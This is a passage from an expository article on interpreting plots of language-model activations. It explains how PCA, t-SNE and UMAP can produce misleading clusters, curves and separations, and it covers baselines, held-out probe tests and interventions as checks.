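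Two groups of activations that overlap in a plot may still differ in the model. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) reports that activations generated from noise and a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions were both hard to tell from real activations in the first two components. Both could still differ from the real activations in the thousands of other dimensions.

Some plots use a probe vector as one axis. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in Llama 3.1 8B. For the second axis, they used the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to the probe vector. The two axes captured 34% of the variance on average. One task used statements about how many of five listed cities were in a given country. True and false statements looked almost indistinguishable in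 the plot, yet the probe ranked a true statement above a false one 82% of the time.

Probe axes can also produce a meaningless separation. Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on 700 to 1,400 statements, and each activation had 4,096 coordinates. With fewer points than coordinates, some direction almost always separates the points perfectly by label, even if the labels are random. A gap along a probe vector is therefore evidence only if it appears for statements that were not in the probe's training data.

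### Clusters and distances in t-SNE and UMAP

PCA shows the data from one fixed angle, whereas t-SNE places each point anew. For each point i, it turns the distances to all the other points into probabilities,

p(j | i) ∝ exp(−d² / 2σ²),

where d is the distance between i and j in the full space and σ is the width of the neighbourhood around i. The user chooses roughly how many neighbours should count, a setting called perplexity, and the program adjusts σ to match. It then moves the points around the page until their neighbour probabilities there, which it calculates with a slightly different formula, resemble the original ones. UMAP works in a similar way but pulls neighbours together more strongly, so its clusters are more compact.

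t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep neighbours together, but neither preserves directions or the distances between clusters. In a comparison by de Bodt and colleagues, t-SNE preserved neighbourhoods best across four datasets, and PCA was among the best at preserving overall distances. Two concept vectors are usually not neighbours whether they are orthogonal or point in opposite directions, so a t-SNE or UMAP plot cannot show whether the concepts are unrelated or opposed.

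The size of the gaps between clusters is also unreliable, because adding the same number to every squared distance leaves a t-SNE plot unchanged. The addition multiplies all the exponentials for point i by the same factor, which cancels when the program scales them to sum to 1. For example, suppose points are 1 apart within a cluster and 2 apart across clusters. Adding 100 to the squared distances, 1 and 4, changes the distances to 10.05 and 10.20. The clusters have almost disappeared, but the plot shows them as clearly as before.

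This can easily happen with concept vectors. If each point has a component of length 7.1 in a direction of its own, the squared distance between every pair rises by about 100. Words have such components, including components for their spelling and secondary meanings.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) measures separation with the silhouette score, which is near 1 for distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that barely differ. In the example above, the score falls from 0.5 to 0.015. The paper proves that every clustered dataset has counterparts that produce exactly the same t-SNE plots but have scores arbitrarily close to 0. The researchers also built such a counterpart for real measurements of 2,638 cells, and the two datasets' plots were practically indistinguishable.

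A t-SNE plot is therefore poor support for a claim of separation. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) argues that its t-SNE plot confirms a "genuine geometric separation" in the activations. Its PCA plots also show the two classes apart, and they are better evidence because if a straight line separates two groups in a PCA plot, a flat boundary separates the same points in the full space.

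Near-orthogonal vectors are especially hard to picture accurately. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by about 1%. Different changes led t-SNE to produce strikingly different pictures, and UMAP was just as unstable. The researchers chose these changes deliberately, so random ones might not have the same effect. But random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions are also almost equally far apart, with 95% of their squared distances within about 3% of the average. If unrelated concepts are nearly orthogonal, small differences in the distances between their vectors could determine the whole picture.

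A single extra point can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated 400 points in 2,000 dimensions that formed two clusters, which t-SNE showed clearly. When they added one point at the average of the others, the clusters vanished from the t-SNE plot, while the PCA plot hardly changed. In high dimensions, each point is only about 0.7 times as far from the average as it is from the other points, so the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of them. t-SNE also tends to place distant outliers inside existing clusters. Adding 1,100 outliers to vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles did not disturb the clusters in the plot.

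Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE shows clusters when they are round and far enough apart. Real data often do not meet these conditions, and *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data* (2021) gives many examples in which t-SNE missed clear clusters. Tuning the settings did not help, and a better value of its objective sometimes came with a worse picture of the clusters.

A better algorithm could not solve the problem in general. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025) prove in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* that, for most possible patterns of neighbours among n points, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and others apart grows with the logarithm of n. They also cite a much stronger 1989 result for ordinary distances, that nearly all patterns need at least n/15 dimensions, or 67 for 1,000 points. The neighbours of real concepts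 are not random, so they may need fewer dimensions. But the logarithmic growth also applies to typical patterns in which each point has few neighbours, and to many patterns with clear clusters.

### Waves and horseshoes from PCA

PCA can produce smooth, regular curves from pure noise. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, simulated a point that took 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions and ran PCA on its positions. On component k, the position after t of n steps is a wave proportional to

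(1/k) · cos(πkt/n).

On the first two components, the walk traces a horseshoe that starts at (1, 0.5), passes through (0, −0.5) halfway and ends at (−1, 0.5), up to scale. The steps around the halfway point are no different from the others, although the path seems to turn round there. In so many dimensions, each random step is nearly orthogonal to all the earlier ones, so the walk keeps moving away from where it has been.

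Principal component k captures 6/(π²k²) of the variance, which is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second. A plot of the first two components therefore captures 76% of the variance in this random walk, compared with 6.6% for the Wikipedia paragraphs. A plot can capture most of the variance and still show a meaningless pattern, although a low share is a reason to distrust a plot.

The waves appear because similarity fades smoothly with distance, as it does in the vectors for months and years. The researchers also analysed a walk that is constantly pulled back towards the origin. Once the walk has settled at a typical distance from the origin, the dot product of two positions falls exponentially with the time between them. According to the theory of Karkada and colleagues, the dot products between year vectors fall in the same way. PCA coordinates depend only on the dot products,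 so the two plots would show the same curve. The curve is good evidence that nearby years have similar vectors, but it is not evidence that the model represents time in a more elaborate way.

Smooth signals can cause the same problem without any randomness. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, describe work by Shinn on recordings from neuroscience, in which PCA produced oscillations that were not in the data. One cause is a signal that occurs at slightly different times in different recordings. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* explains this with a single bell-shaped signal z(t). If it arrives early by a small time τ, the recording is approximately

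z(t + τ) ≈ z(t) + τ · z′(t),

where z′ is the slope of the signal. Since τ varies between recordings, PCA finds a second component shaped like the slope, and then further ones, although there is only one signal.

Plots of how a network changes during training are prone to this artefact. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the variance shares for an image network's weights during training resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) therefore warns against reading turning points in such plots as turning points in training. The paper relies on one trend in its own plot only because separate loss measurements show the same trend.

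### When a picture is evidence

De Bodt and colleagues defend low-dimensional plots as a way to find things that nobody thought to look for. In their own work, they found clusters of retracted papers and duplicated samples this way. They recommend testing every discovery independently, and warn against running further analyses on the two-dimensional coordinates.

A picture is stronger evidence if researchers predicted it beforehand. Any twelve points in a plane have some order around their centre. If all orders were equally likely, the months would appear in calendar order, in either direction, in only about one in 20 million plots. The seven days of the week would appear in order in one in 360. If a researcher's first plot shows the months in order, it is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but someone who searches 1,000 planes for the days of the week in order should expect to find about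 three by chance.

For the vectors that represent years, Karkada and colleagues correctly predicted the frequency and height of the wave on each component. They also printed the full table of dot products beside the plots, so readers can check relations that the plotted components don't show.

Values computed in the full space are a useful check on a picture, even without a theory. *Representations in Motion* uses PCA plots only as illustrations and computes every cosine from the complete activations. For networks with too many features to draw, Elhage and colleagues show a coloured grid of the dot products between all pairs of vectors. The grid is harder to read than a drawing of arrows, but it does not distort any angle.

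A baseline shows whether the method would have produced the picture anyway. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* used nonsense categories and untrained vectors as baselines, and they gave the same plots as the animal words. A commenter on the post pointed out that this happened partly because the axes came from the same words that the plot displayed. Plotting words that were not used to choose the axes avoids this problem.

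The training data can also serve as a baseline. Prieto and colleagues applied PCA directly to their record of which months occur in which passages of text, and the months already formed a circle. The circle in the network's vectors is therefore evidence that training preserved a pattern in the text, but not that training created it.

Researchers need an intervention, not just these checks, to show whether a model uses the arrangement. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B both have a circle of weekdays, but the evidence that Mistral uses its circle is that changing a day's position on the circle changed the model's answers.
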